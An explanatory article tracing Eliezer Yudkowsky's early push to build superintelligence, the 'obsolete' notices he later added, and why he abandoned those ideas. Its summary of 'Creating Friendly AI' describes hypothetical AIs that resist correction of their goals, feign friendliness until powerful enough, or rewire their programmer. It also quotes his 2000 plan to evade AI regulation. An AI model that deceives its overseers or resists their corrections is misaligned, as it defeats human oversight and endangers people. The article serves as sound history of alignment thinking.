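# Eliezer Yudkowsky's "obsolete" notices on his early writings

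## What did Yudkowsky write before 2002?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 11 September 1979, according to the EA Forum) is an American AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He is best known for his warnings about superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human. He gave a typical warning in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an article for *Time*, where he wrote that people who get superhuman AI wrong on the first try cannot learn from the mistake "because you are dead".

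As a teenager and into his early twenties, Yudkowsky held the opposite of his later view and urged people to build a smarter-than-human mind as fast as they could. Between 1996 and 2002 he published essays, a strategic plan and several technical designs for building one. On his site he now calls everything he dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", but copies of many of the texts are still online and people still read them.

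Yudkowsky found an early audience on the mailing list of the Extropians, an online group of techno-optimist, libertarian transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology). The group flourished in the 1990s. According to *A double feature on the Extropians*, its prominent members included Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson and Eric Drexler, who all went on to write about the long-term future of technology.

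The idea that occupied him there came from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence and compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. Yudkowsky found the idea in a library copy of another Vinge book, *True Names*, where Vinge wrote that human history would reach "a place where extrapolation breaks down". Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, recalled thinking that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. He published his first essay on the subject at 17, a few months after reading the book.

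In 2000 he co-founded a non-profit, the Singularity Institute, to do the work. It is the organisation that now goes by the name MIRI.

### The vocabulary

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined the "Singularity" as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, a narrower meaning than most people give the word today. Once it existed, this intelligence would do the inventing, and human forecasters would have to guess the decisions of something smarter than themselves. The definition doesn't require computers to keep getting faster or any quantity to become infinite, although Yudkowsky relied on both in his first essay.

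The "intelligence explosion" is an older idea, from the statistician I. J. Good. *The Singularity*, a long analysis of the subject by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), opens with Good's 1965 argument. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could do the same, and so on, until human intelligence was left far behind.

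Yudkowsky proposed setting this off with a "seed AI". In a November 1999 mailing-list post, he said that he had invented the term, which he defined as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite its code and architecture. It would start out less intelligent than a human and redesign itself to be somewhat more intelligent. It would then use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it either ran out of hardware or became intelligent enough to make better hardware through nanotechnology.

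Yudkowsky used "nanotechnology" to mean molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. In *The Plan to Singularity* he also called it the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, because he expected people to fight wars with it. This was why he was in a hurry. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote.

### The announcement of November 1996

On 18 November 1996, Yudkowsky told the Extropians about two new web pages, which he described as, in his humble opinion, "of interest to all humans on the planet Earth" (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Sites*).

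Yudkowsky's early writings included "Staring into the Singularity", which he described as an attempt to convey how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, and how futile it was to discuss life after their arrival. It also contained what he called the Interim Meaning of Life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" It was interim because he expected better minds to take over the question. In his later plan, a seed AI would improve itself until it could "decide what to do next".

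The other page, "Algernon's Law", was about improving human brains. The law holds that "any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage". The reasoning is that evolution has had a very long time to find easy improvements, so if a simple change would make people cleverer without any drawback, they would already have it. Enhancement could still be worthwhile, because a change that is bad for an animal that has to find food and raise young can be good for a person who mostly wants to think. Yudkowsky offered the page as a practical guide, with steps for producing an "Algernon" (named after the enhanced laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story) who would be unusually good at creative design and causal analysis.

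Some readers objected to the tone. By December, one had told him privately that he was treating many important open questions as settled. Yudkowsky sent his reply, *Re: Singularity-worship*, to the whole list because, he said, other people were still having trouble with his working definition of the meaning of life.

### The argument about computing speed

"Staring into the Singularity" opens by observing that computing speed doubles every two years. Yudkowsky then qualifies this twice. He first says that speed doubles every two years *of work*, since chips improve only because engineers improve them. He then says that it doubles every two *subjective* years of work, meaning two years as the engineers experience them.

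With human engineers the qualifications change nothing, because two subjective years are two calendar years. But if AIs of human ability do the engineering and run on the chips they design, they take two years to double the speed of computers the first time. On the new chips they think twice as fast, so the next two subjective years of work take one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months.

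| Doubling | Calendar time it takes | Total time elapsed | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 × human |
| 2 | 1 year | 3 years | 4 × human |
| 3 | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 × human |
| 4 | 3 months | 3.75 years | 16 × human |
| 10 | about 1.4 days | 3.996 years | 1,024 × human |

The total is a geometric series in which each term is half the one before:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 ÷ (1 − ½) = 4 years.

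Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, and at the end of the fourth year the speed has no finite value. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, which is presumably part of the word's appeal here. The figure of four years depends on the AIs changing chips only once per doubling. If they upgraded continuously, the total would be 2 ÷ ln 2, or about 2.9 years. The argument predates 1996. Chalmers calls it the "speed explosion" and traces it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff.

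The sum is correct. Whether any real research programme would follow it is another matter, and the opening lines leave several assumptions unstated.

The argument about AIs requires thinking time to be the only limit on chip research. But a new chip also needs factories and test runs, which do not speed up when the designer thinks faster. Yudkowsky (2008) later guessed, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, that giving Intel's staff far slower or far faster computers would change an eighteen-month doubling time by about a month either way. This does not refute the argument about AIs, because human engineers do not think faster when they have faster computers, but it does suggest that computing power was not the main limit on their work.

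Each doubling must also take the same amount of work as the last. If every doubling instead takes *r* times as much research as the one before, the total time is 4 ÷ (2 − *r*) years, provided *r* is less than 2. With *r* = 1 this gives Yudkowsky's four years, and with *r* = 1.5 it gives eight. With *r* = 2 every doubling takes two calendar years, as it did with human engineers, and there is no explosion. The conclusion therefore depends on how quickly the problems get harder, and Yudkowsky holds the difficulty constant in his opening steps.

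Chalmers points out that physical limits, such as finite energy, would also stop the series before it reached infinity. He does not think this matters much, since human brains are probably nowhere near those limits. The table supports his view, because ten doublings would already give a thousandfold increase.

The gap between speed and intelligence seems to me more serious for what Yudkowsky wanted to show.

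Yudkowsky had said the essay was about minds too intelligent for humans to comprehend, but running a thousand times faster than a person does not by itself make a mind more intelligent. For this reason, Chalmers treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, and then combines them. If a machine can produce, within two subjective years, a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and the pattern continues indefinitely, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years. The 10% gain is an assumption that the speed argument alone does not support.

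### The year 2021

Yudkowsky also put a date in the essay. The blogger Laurel Papworth quoted its opening in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005). Yudkowsky wrote there that, given current computing speeds, the current doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power, "the numbers match in: 2021", and that he would personally like to do it sooner. Papworth replied with an old joke about extrapolation, in which Elvis impersonators multiply so fast that by 2019 they make up a third of the world's population.

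Chalmers likewise reports that Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021. Read literally, though, the passage gives 2021 as the year in which computers match the brain, and the four-year series begins only once AIs have reached human equivalence. On that reading the Singularity itself falls in 2025. It is also unclear whether the date goes back to 1996, because Yudkowsky kept revising the essay. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, is a version dated 27 May 2001, and both quotations come from after that. (This is the version that the programmer George Hotz listed in July 2023 among five links that shaped how he thinks.)

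Either way, the forecast is based only on hardware. A computer with the brain's processing power would still need someone to write the program that makes it an AI, and Chalmers judged in 2010 that software had always been the bigger bottleneck.

### From faster chips to better code

In September 1998, less than two years after announcing the essay, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he had got "large chunks of it wrong". By then he was working on a different route to superintelligence, in which software mattered at least as much as hardware.

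He set it out in a reply to Max More, a leading Extropian. More was sure that people would eventually build human-level AI, but doubted it would then leap to drastic superintelligence. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called this the best objection anyone had raised and answered it using three quantities. *Power* is the computing hardware the AI has. *Efficiency* is how much intelligence its program gets out of that power. *Intelligence* is the result, and it feeds back into efficiency because a more intelligent AI can write more efficient code for itself.

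If each gain in intelligence leads, through better code, to a further gain *k* times as large, the outcome depends on *k*. If *k* stays below 1, the gains shrink and add up to a finite total, which Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. With *k* = ½, for example, the total is twice the first gain. If *k* is 1 or more, the process sustains itself, and he called the point where this begins the Transcend Point. Hardware can stay fixed throughout the early stages and grows sharply only once the AI can improve circuits or nanotechnology.

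More's objection had some force against this picture, and Yudkowsky strengthened it. All humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, so perhaps there is a universal bottleneck at that level. Yudkowsky's own Algernon's Law even seemed to predict one, and he described himself as "hoist on my own petard". He replied that human brains are wired by a genetic program, which doesn't improve when the person gets smarter, so the human plateau is little evidence of a limit on a mind that can rewrite itself. He expected an AI to stall below the human level, before it understood its own architecture, and then to quickly surpass it.

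The answer is reasonable, but it only removes a reason to think *k* falls below 1 at the human level. Yudkowsky had no measurements of *k*, and he conceded at least twice in the same text that More could be right.

### The other main texts

- **September 1998:** "Coding a Transhuman AI", a design for a seed AI. It was about half finished when Yudkowsky (1998), in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, announced it, and Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, announced a new version on 18 May 2000 with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived."
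- **1998:** "Singularity Analysis", which besides the reply to More contains a catalogue of reasons why superintelligences might leave humanity alone.
- **1999, updated 2000:** Yudkowsky (1999), in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, told a general audience that humanity's role is "to become or create our successors".
- **1 January 2000:** "The Plan to Singularity", a strategy for building seed AI through open-source software and a new AI industry, with 2010 as the target date in Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*.
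- **1 January 2000, revised 19 April 2001:** Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, set out what it meant to be a Singularitarian, his word for someone who works to bring the Singularity about.
- **2001:** Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, turned to the question of how to design an AI whose actions would be good for humans.
- **2002:** "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a book chapter that Yudkowsky no longer considers useful for building AI from scratch, but still thinks a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved.

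## What do the notices say, and when did they appear?

Yudkowsky has put warnings on particular essays ("page notices") and has told visitors to his site to disregard everything he wrote up to a certain year ("blanket notices"). The oldest notice with a known date is a page notice from 2000, when he was still trying to build a seed AI as fast as possible. That notice had nothing to do with AI being dangerous.

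### "The Plan to Singularity"

That notice is on "The Plan to Singularity". Yudkowsky's target was 2010, though he would have preferred to finish by 2005. The dates were his estimate of how long people had before more destructive technologies arrived, not the dates he thought most likely.

He also thought a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget, so he wanted to spread the work:

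1. A small team designs a core AI architecture, "Aicore", and releases it as open-source software for volunteers to test and improve.
2. Companies adopt it as a programming tool. Yudkowsky thought source code was the natural domain of AI, and compared a human programmer to a blind painter. By his figures, information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so a tool that made software cheaper could support a whole industry.
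3. That industry improves the AI for profit, and the project gets the improvements back.
4. A non-profit, the Singularity Institute, pays for the last stage and runs the finished seed AI on rented supercomputers.

In the plan, Yudkowsky hoped for "no interference from politicians" and wanted his supporters to be ready to oppose regulation of AI, or to evade it if it passed. If the law became too inconvenient, the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China. He had already dropped the idea of running the final program across the internet, largely because it would have given regulators and protesters an easy target.

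Eight months after publishing all this, Yudkowsky marked large parts of it obsolete. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology, gives the date as 1 September 2000, five weeks after he and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute. The wording of the notice comes from a copy last modified on 25 April 2001, where he wrote that "much of this document has become obsolete." He explained that the AI industry might turn out to be unnecessary and that the institute had no current plans to develop its AI as open source. The long technological timeline had shrunk to three stages, with a private research team designing the seed AI. Most of the advice on how to set up a Singularity Institute was out of date, since one now existed.

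He made these changes because he had become more optimistic. He thought his new design, the second version of "Coding a Transhuman AI", might allow a team to build a seed AI with fewer resources than he had expected. If the problem proved harder, the old strategies "would still be a valid fallback plan". "Obsolete" here therefore means that he had revised his plan to build superintelligence, which he had not yet disavowed. His list of obsolete parts does not include the 2010 target, the race against nanotechnology or the advice about evading regulation.

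### "The Singularitarian Principles"

The other manifesto of January 2000 had no warning at the top when Yudkowsky revised it on 19 April 2001. In it he redefined "Singularitarian", which had meant someone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity, to require action as well. He roughly rated helping when an opportunity came along as 25% activism, looking for opportunities as 50%, and planning and creating them as 80%.

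Activism was one of four principles that he treated as part of the definition. The others were:

- **Singularity:** what a person believes about the Singularity shapes that person's character, although it should make little difference to what they do.
- **Ultratechnology:** the Singularity is a natural event that people cause with technology. Singularitarians could have religious motives as long as they kept them out of the engineering.
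- **Globalism:** a Singularitarian wants a Singularity for the whole human race and is willing to share its fate. Someone who hoped to become the first uploaded mind and leave everyone else behind did not qualify.

Yudkowsky called the remaining principles "descriptive", meaning that people could reject them and still be Singularitarians. They included Apotheosis, the hope of endless growth for every human being, and Independence, which made being a Singularitarian a personal decision and gave him no special authority to define the term.

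Yudkowsky posted the warning some time in the decade after April 2001. In *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum about whether "Creating Friendly AI" was still worth reading, one participant mentioned that the Principles had "a big 'obsolete' warning at the top". The discussion probably took place in about 2011, since "Creating Friendly AI" came out in June 2001 and the person who started the discussion thought it looked ten years old. By January 2016 the Principles were also in a folder named "obsolete" on Yudkowsky's site.

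### Notices on other essays

The page notice on *Singularity Fun Theory* is easier to interpret. In that essay, Yudkowsky (2002) argued that people who live forever need not eventually run out of fun, so long as they stay emotionally involved in an ever-expanding supply of new problems. The essay is dated 25 January 2002, and a line at the top now states that the "Fun Theory Sequence" on LessWrong has made it obsolete. LessWrong opened in 2009, so the line was added that year or later.

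This is the most useful kind of notice because it directs the reader to the replacement. It also doesn't suggest that the author was embarrassed by the original. An author who writes a longer treatment of the same question to replace a first attempt may still agree with most of the original.

The date of any notice on "Staring into the Singularity" is unknown. Yudkowsky was already criticising the essay in 1998 and still revising it in 2001, so he criticised it years before he abandoned it. "Creating Friendly AI" has no dated page notice either. Participants in the LessWrong discussion already knew that he considered it obsolete, so he had told people by about 2011.

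### The blanket notices

In a mailing-list post of 29 December 2004, Yudkowsky mentioned in passing having been "so mistaken earlier in my life about the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences). Only the list's subscribers would have seen the remark.

The earliest blanket notice that can be dated with any confidence was on Yudkowsky's homepage. A reader copied it into a comment under a blog post he published in November 2007. The notice began "Most of my old writing is horrifically obsolete". Yudkowsky told readers to assume that a different person with the same name had written everything from 2001 or earlier, and added at the end that "2002-2003 is an iffy call."

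The comment must have been written after the post, and probably before September 2008, because someone who replied joked about having "information from the future" and recommended an essay from that month. Yudkowsky may have put the notice up well before anyone quoted it.

The notice puzzled the reader because, as far as he could tell, most of Yudkowsky's important writing on AI was "old". He asked which ideas Yudkowsky had given up and what had replaced them. His question was fair, because people could use the year in the notice to tell which texts to distrust, but without a list of errors they couldn't tell which arguments to distrust.

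The current homepage has a shorter version. Yudkowsky still attributes anything from 2001 or earlier to "a different person" and adds, "I do not share his opinions." He no longer expresses doubt about 2002 and 2003. The page's current text must date from 2013 or later, because he describes himself as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a name the institute adopted that year. The sentence about the different person could be much older.

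Yudkowsky's page about the Singularity, where he uses the phrase "completely obsolete" and sets the cutoff a year later, at 2002, is harder to date. It describes a book as "now supposed to come out in late 2006", so he must have written that part in 2006 or shortly before. But the page also uses the institute's post-2013 name, even where he discusses what "Singularity" meant when the institute was founded. He probably wrote much of the page around 2006, and someone later substituted the new name. If the blanket notice was in the original text, it is older than the one the reader quoted, but it may have been added later.

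| Where | Wording | Cut-off year | Earliest known date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older homepage | "horrifically obsolete"; "a different person" | 2001, with 2002–2003 "an iffy call" | Quoted after November 2007, probably before September 2008 |
| Present homepage | "a different person"; "I do not share his opinions" | 2001 | Unknown; current form is from 2013 or later |
| Singularity page | "completely obsolete" | 2002 | Unknown; possibly about 2006 |

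The difference between 2001 and 2002 may be an oversight, since Yudkowsky says on the homepage that he still needs to "get around to reorganizing this website". But the two current notices could also both be right. He may disown the opinions he published up to 2001, but consider his work from 2002 merely out of date and still agree with some of it.

For some texts the choice of year makes no difference. All three notices cover "Creating Friendly AI", from June 2001. None of them covers "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), his attempt to say what people might want a Friendly AI to do. He lists it on the Singularity page under "Older Essays" without a warning.

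Yudkowsky's notices conflict on "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", which he wrote in 2002. The paper is not covered by the notice on his present homepage, is doubtful according to the older homepage, and is "completely obsolete" according to the Singularity page. On that same page, however, he says it is still a decent hypothesis, which is hard to reconcile with calling it obsolete. The paper was written as a chapter for a book due in late 2006, so a reader who went by the book's date would not think that any of the cut-offs applied.

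"Singularity Fun Theory", dated January 2002, poses a similar problem, because Yudkowsky recommends what appears to be the same essay on the Singularity page. The entry is titled "A Theory of Fun", but its description repeats the essay's opening questions almost word for word. He lists it above the heading "Older Essays", alongside work he presents as current. So he evidently did not mean "everything dated 2002 or earlier" literally, and the phrase works better as a general warning than as a rule for deciding which texts he stands by.

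*Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, a LessWrong post, draws the line elsewhere. It says that, to the compiler's knowledge, "everything on AI before 2006 is now obsolete", which would include "Coherent Extrapolated Volition". But this is the compiler's own judgement, and the only explanation given is that the field moves quickly.

Under the same post, a user asked where to find a story Yudkowsky had written at fourteen. Another user replied that the author was a different person with the same name, but later retracted this because they had read Yudkowsky's attempt to distance himself from his youthful work "overly literally".

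### "Brand control"

The participant who mentioned the warning on the Principles was an admirer complaining about it. In *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, this person argued that everyone should read "Creating Friendly AI" because it tackled the problem from scratch and made many specific suggestions, which most writers on machine ethics did not. The admirer accused Yudkowsky of "brand control", saying he had "condemned, deleted, and/or simply refused to release" a great deal of excellent work, including "Algernon's Law" and some short introductions on the institute's site.

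None of the other participants responded directly to the accusation, but several discussed whether the document deserved its label. One, who had also published a lot of writing that no longer reflected their views, sympathised with Yudkowsky and agreed that the document was obsolete, but knew a few people at the institute who thought it made important points that appeared nowhere else. Another thought it simplest to call the document obsolete because "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" had largely replaced it, and added that the institute's thinking was fluid and did not follow any single paper. These replies suggest that Yudkowsky had an ordinary reason for the label, which was to keep people from mistaking the old proposal for his newer one.

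The admirer also claimed that the Principles had received their warning "for just a few sentences" that supported the Singularity in general when they should have supported a friendly one. The text does not match this claim, because Yudkowsky made support for the Singularity in general part of the definition of a Singularitarian. He let people support only a particular kind of Singularity, but he did not require it.

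Under Globalism, a person who expected the Singularity to exterminate humanity could still count as a Singularitarian, if they expected to die with everyone else. Under Apotheosis, Yudkowsky considered the possibility that superintelligences would have no use for people and would break them up for atoms. "Perhaps, in such a case, the superintelligences are right and we are wrong," he wrote. He later came to regard that outcome as a catastrophe, so he had good reason to put a warning on the whole document.

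The complaint is harder to dismiss for "Algernon's Law". That page was about improving human brains, so Yudkowsky's change of mind about superintelligence would not by itself explain why he withdrew it. He may have come to think its claims were wrong or disliked being associated with them, but the admirer offered no evidence of his motive.

Yudkowsky's institute later reissued "Creating Friendly AI" as a PDF under its new name, MIRI. A copy archived in November 2018 has no warning on the title page, in the abstract or in the preface. The preface still describes version 1.0 as the "current version" and invites comments. Endorsements from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler appear above the preface.

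In the table of contents for the chapter on policy, Yudkowsky put minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment (giving up a technology altogether), presumably because he thought both would do more harm than good. Nothing in the PDF's opening pages indicates that he argued in *Time* in 2023 that even a pause in AI development would not be enough.

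## Which ideas did he reject, and why?

The notices contain almost no reasons. Yudkowsky explained his reasons in blog posts from September and October 2008, which he later collected as *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (2017) and described as an illustration of how irrational belief works. He therefore picked episodes with a lesson, and he was writing six to eleven years after the events. In one of the posts, *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he said that he was unsure what order things had happened in, "let alone what year," that he could not stand to read his old writing, and that people who had been there had already corrected him once.

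He described parts of the same change in "Creating Friendly AI" in 2001 and again in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" in 2004, so readers can check his later account against those texts.

### The argument of 1997

At seventeen or so, Yudkowsky believed that any superintelligence would do what was right, and he set out to prove that building one was right too. He reconstructed the proof in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, which the website Read the Sequences has republished. It went roughly like this:

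1. Either life has a meaning or it has none.
2. If it has none, every outcome has a utility of zero (utility is a number for how good an outcome is). Nothing anyone does then makes a difference, so this possibility drops out of the calculation.
3. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is.
4. Philosophers have failed to find the meaning in 2,500 years, so the problem is probably too hard for humans.
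5. A superintelligence could find it, and would then act on it.
6. So if anything is right, building a superintelligence is.

He also answered people who said that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He argued that either this would be the right thing to do or nothing was right, in which case building the machine could not be wrong.

The second step does most of the work. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, and *V* the value of building a superintelligence if it does. The expected gain from building one is

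*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pV*

which is positive for any *p* above zero, provided *V* is positive. Yudkowsky could therefore admit to serious doubts about whether life had a meaning without changing his plans at all.

He later noticed that the argument did not depend on the value being zero. If every outcome were worth 100, choices would make no difference either, so the possibility that everything is equally meaningful would also cancel out. A possibility cancels out only if it makes no outcome better than any other, and he had never shown that this follows from life having no meaning.

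He had assumed it because he thought of "should" as a force that would move any mind that understood it. On that view, something is right only if the argument for it would persuade every possible mind, so if no such argument exists, nothing is right. But this isn't what people mean by "right", since someone who doubts that any argument could persuade every possible mind can still object to being killed.

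Once people's ordinary preferences count, the zero in the formula becomes some other number. If a superintelligence would do ten times as much harm in a world without universal moral truths as it would do good in a world with them, then building it is a good bet only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%. These figures are invented, but any such figures would have required him to ask how likely his theory of morality was to be true, which he hadn't needed to do in the original argument. The fifth step rests on the same mistake, since an AI that worked out what humans mean by "right" might not be motivated to do what is right.

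Yudkowsky knew the standard objection that nobody can derive an "ought" from facts alone. He replied that by similar reasoning nothing could exist, because things only come from other things. He grouped morality with consciousness and the existence of the universe as problems beyond human concepts, and guessed that the solution involved new physics, perhaps with time loops. This made a superintelligence seem even more necessary. Later, he thought he had been relating one thing he didn't understand to another.

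He was good at finding flaws in other people's arguments, and thought he would have found this one if he had tried as hard to refute his own. His excuse for not stopping to define "intelligence" or "meaning" was that he believed he was racing against nanotechnological weapons.

### The first doubt

The doubt that eventually led him to reject the argument seemed minor to him at first. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, also on Read the Sequences, it occurred to him in 2000 that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Under his theory, respecting their wishes would not be particularly right in a meaningless world. But those people would still have a reason to oppose his project and support a rival that did respect their wishes, and the conflict could interfere with the right outcome if life turned out to be meaningful.

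He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and presumably didn't want to die in either case. Yudkowsky didn't want Atkins to regret helping him, so he began working out a "fallback morality" that programmers could write into an AI in case it found no moral truths on its own.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he wrote that he had made his "huge philosophical blunder" at sixteen and had not acknowledged the problem until he was twenty. He turned 21 on 11 September 2000, about six weeks after the institute was founded. If he remembered both his age and Atkins's role correctly, the doubt came in those six weeks. He marked "The Plan to Singularity" obsolete in the same period, for reasons unrelated to this doubt.

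"Creating Friendly AI" (2001), the account closest to the events, is a little different. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that he had spent a year or two relying entirely on the possibility of an objective morality. He gave up that position because he realised that even an objective morality might require "seed content", meaning that programmers would have to give the AI something to start from before it could find the rest. He didn't mention Atkins there. The two accounts are compatible, because worrying about Atkins could have led him to examine the problem and notice the need for seed content. But the 2001 account is probably the better evidence for his technical reason, since he wrote it within about a year of the events.

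Yudkowsky did not yet say he had been wrong. He recalled treating Friendly AI as a contingency plan, which let him admit a small chance of error, then a slightly larger one, without having to rethink the whole project. He gave up on an open-source effort but still wanted the institute to start programming as soon as it had the money.

He was more alarmed in his published work than this suggests. In "Creating Friendly AI" (2001) he said that the future of humanity was at stake, and described how an AI whose goals had gone wrong might pretend to be Friendly until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. But in 2008 he said that he had not known at the time whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips, and had recommended a Friendly design "just to be sure".

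### What "Creating Friendly AI" proposed

Yudkowsky's design gave the AI one ultimate goal, or "supergoal", of Friendliness. Every other goal would be a subgoal, desirable only to the extent that the AI predicted it would lead to Friendliness. Self-improvement, for example, would be a subgoal because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good. He warned programmers never to make self-improvement a goal in its own right, even if they wanted the AI to spend most of its time on it.

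Yudkowsky saw that if the programmers described Friendliness wrongly, an AI with an ordinary goal system would stop them from correcting the mistake. Suppose an AI is certain of three supergoals and the programmers want to delete the third. After the deletion, its future self would work towards only two of its present goals. The AI judges that outcome by the goals it has now, so it refuses the change.

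His solution was to make the AI uncertain about its own supergoals. It would treat "Friendliness" as something outside itself that it was trying to learn about, and the programmers' statements as evidence. It would then have a reason to accept corrections, because it would expect a corrected goal to be closer to the real one. Yudkowsky called this "external reference semantics".

He illustrated the problem with imaginary conversations in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The first AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer and won't change its mind when the programmer objects. The second has a rule about satisfying the programmer, so it plans to rewire the programmer's brain to be satisfied. The third accepts the correction, but it has already transformed the Midwest. The fourth is the only one that checks before acting, because it remembers misunderstanding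 its goals in the past.

The AI would also need to know where the programmers' ideas about Friendliness came from, and Yudkowsky added two mechanisms for this:

- **Shaper/anchor semantics:** the AI learns the causes of human moral judgements ("shapers") as well as the judgements themselves. If someone proposes that requests from people whose surnames end in "p" should count for half as much, most people reject the idea immediately because they see no reason for it. An AI with the same underlying preference for equal treatment could reject it too.
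- **Causal validity semantics:** the AI sees its own code as an attempt to carry out its makers' intentions. Someone who means to type "friendly" and gets "frqendly" deletes the "q". The AI should deal with mistakes in its own design in the same way, including philosophical ones, and rewrite itself as its makers should have written it.

Finally, he wanted the outcome to be the same whoever the programmers were. The AI would overlay the psychology that all humans share. People's selfish desires would mostly cancel out, because each person favours themselves, while their altruistic desires would reinforce each other. He thought that with all this in place, the AI could handle any moral problem that a human could, although he called that conclusion "still very tentative".

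### Why he gave the proposal up

Three years later, Yudkowsky wrote that his younger self "didn't get the theory right on his first try, not even close." He still thought he had been right to ask how to build an AI that would let people correct its goals and would keep letting them as it rewrote itself. He could also see the beginnings of his new theory in the old one.

In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted to settle the most basic questions of fairness by a majority vote of humanity's overlaid psychology. Under his new theory in 2004, the AI would instead work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then Fred wants box B in this sense. Yudkowsky also dropped majority rule, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity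 might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

Yudkowsky also came to doubt objective morality. In 2001 he still considered it a real possibility and said he would take it if he could get it. By 2004 he thought it "quite unlikely" that a grand unifying theory of morality existed, although he designed the new proposal to work even if one did.

More importantly for the old design, he now thought the hardest part of Friendly AI was finding any framework for an AI's goals that didn't automatically wipe out humanity. One of his examples was an AI trained to make humans smile, which might end up filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. It would have learned a goal that fitted its training but wasn't the one its trainers intended.

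The 2001 design could fail in the same way. The programmers were to teach the AI what Friendliness was, partly by telling it when it had been Friendly, and the AI would use what it learned to correct itself. If it learned the wrong meaning, it could keep correcting itself towards the wrong target. Yudkowsky had tried to guard against this with his two extra mechanisms, but the AI would have to learn those correctly too.

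He also added a note to the replacement, "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", saying that it had gone out of date in two days and that nothing he had tried to write in the previous three years was still current when he published it. Those three years go back roughly to "Creating Friendly AI".

### Why he dropped "Levels of Organization"

Yudkowsky abandoned "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" as a guide to building AI for a separate reason, unrelated to morality. He released the draft in April 2002 and described it in *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'* as the institute's attempt at a general theory of intelligence. In the paper (2002), he divided intelligence into five levels: code, sensory modalities such as vision, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Each level builds on the one before, so a mind forms concepts from sensory experience and combines them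 into thoughts.

A reader named Emil Gilliam pointed out that Yudkowsky's picture of AI closely resembled his picture of the human mind. Yudkowsky did not want to copy the human mind, which he knew evolution had put together haphazardly, but he had described the levels of human thinking without proposing any others for an AI. He told Gilliam that a "Completely Alien Mind Design" might be possible, but that engineers would probably find it too hard to understand while building it.

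He later considered this an excuse. He argued in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that someone who understands how a thing works can usually build it in a different form, whereas someone who doesn't understand flight will think a flying machine needs feathers. He had been writing about the evolution of human intelligence while thinking he was writing about AI. That is why he still defends the theory on his site as a hypothesis about humans.

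### The optimization process

The paper left Yudkowsky with evolution and human intelligence as two examples of things that produce complicated designs, and he thought of them as opposites. He found a third while writing a science-fiction story. Its plot involved a physical effect that forced a particular outcome, and therefore whatever earlier events were needed to bring it about. Like evolution and intelligence, the effect made some futures far more likely than others, though it did not think or evolve.

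From these three cases he arrived at the general idea of an optimization process, which "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible." He found this more useful than the idea of an agent pursuing goals, because people tend to imagine that an agent could reflect on its goals and realise they were foolish, but don't expect this of a physical effect.

He could now describe an AI as a model that predicts what each action will lead to and a separate utility function that ranks the results. A more intelligent AI has a better model, but improving the model doesn't change the ranking, and a programmer could make the ranking favour anything. This contradicted the central assumption of the 1997 argument, that a sufficiently intelligent mind would come to want the right things.

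Yudkowsky later concluded that his 1997 design would "pointlessly wipe out the human species." He thought that, to the extent the design was coherent enough to do anything, it would have converted everything it could ever reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. He did not explain why in that post, but his reasoning was presumably that an AI searching for the meaning of life, without knowing what it is, has reason to collect whatever would be useful for any purpose, and would keep collecting if there were nothing to find.

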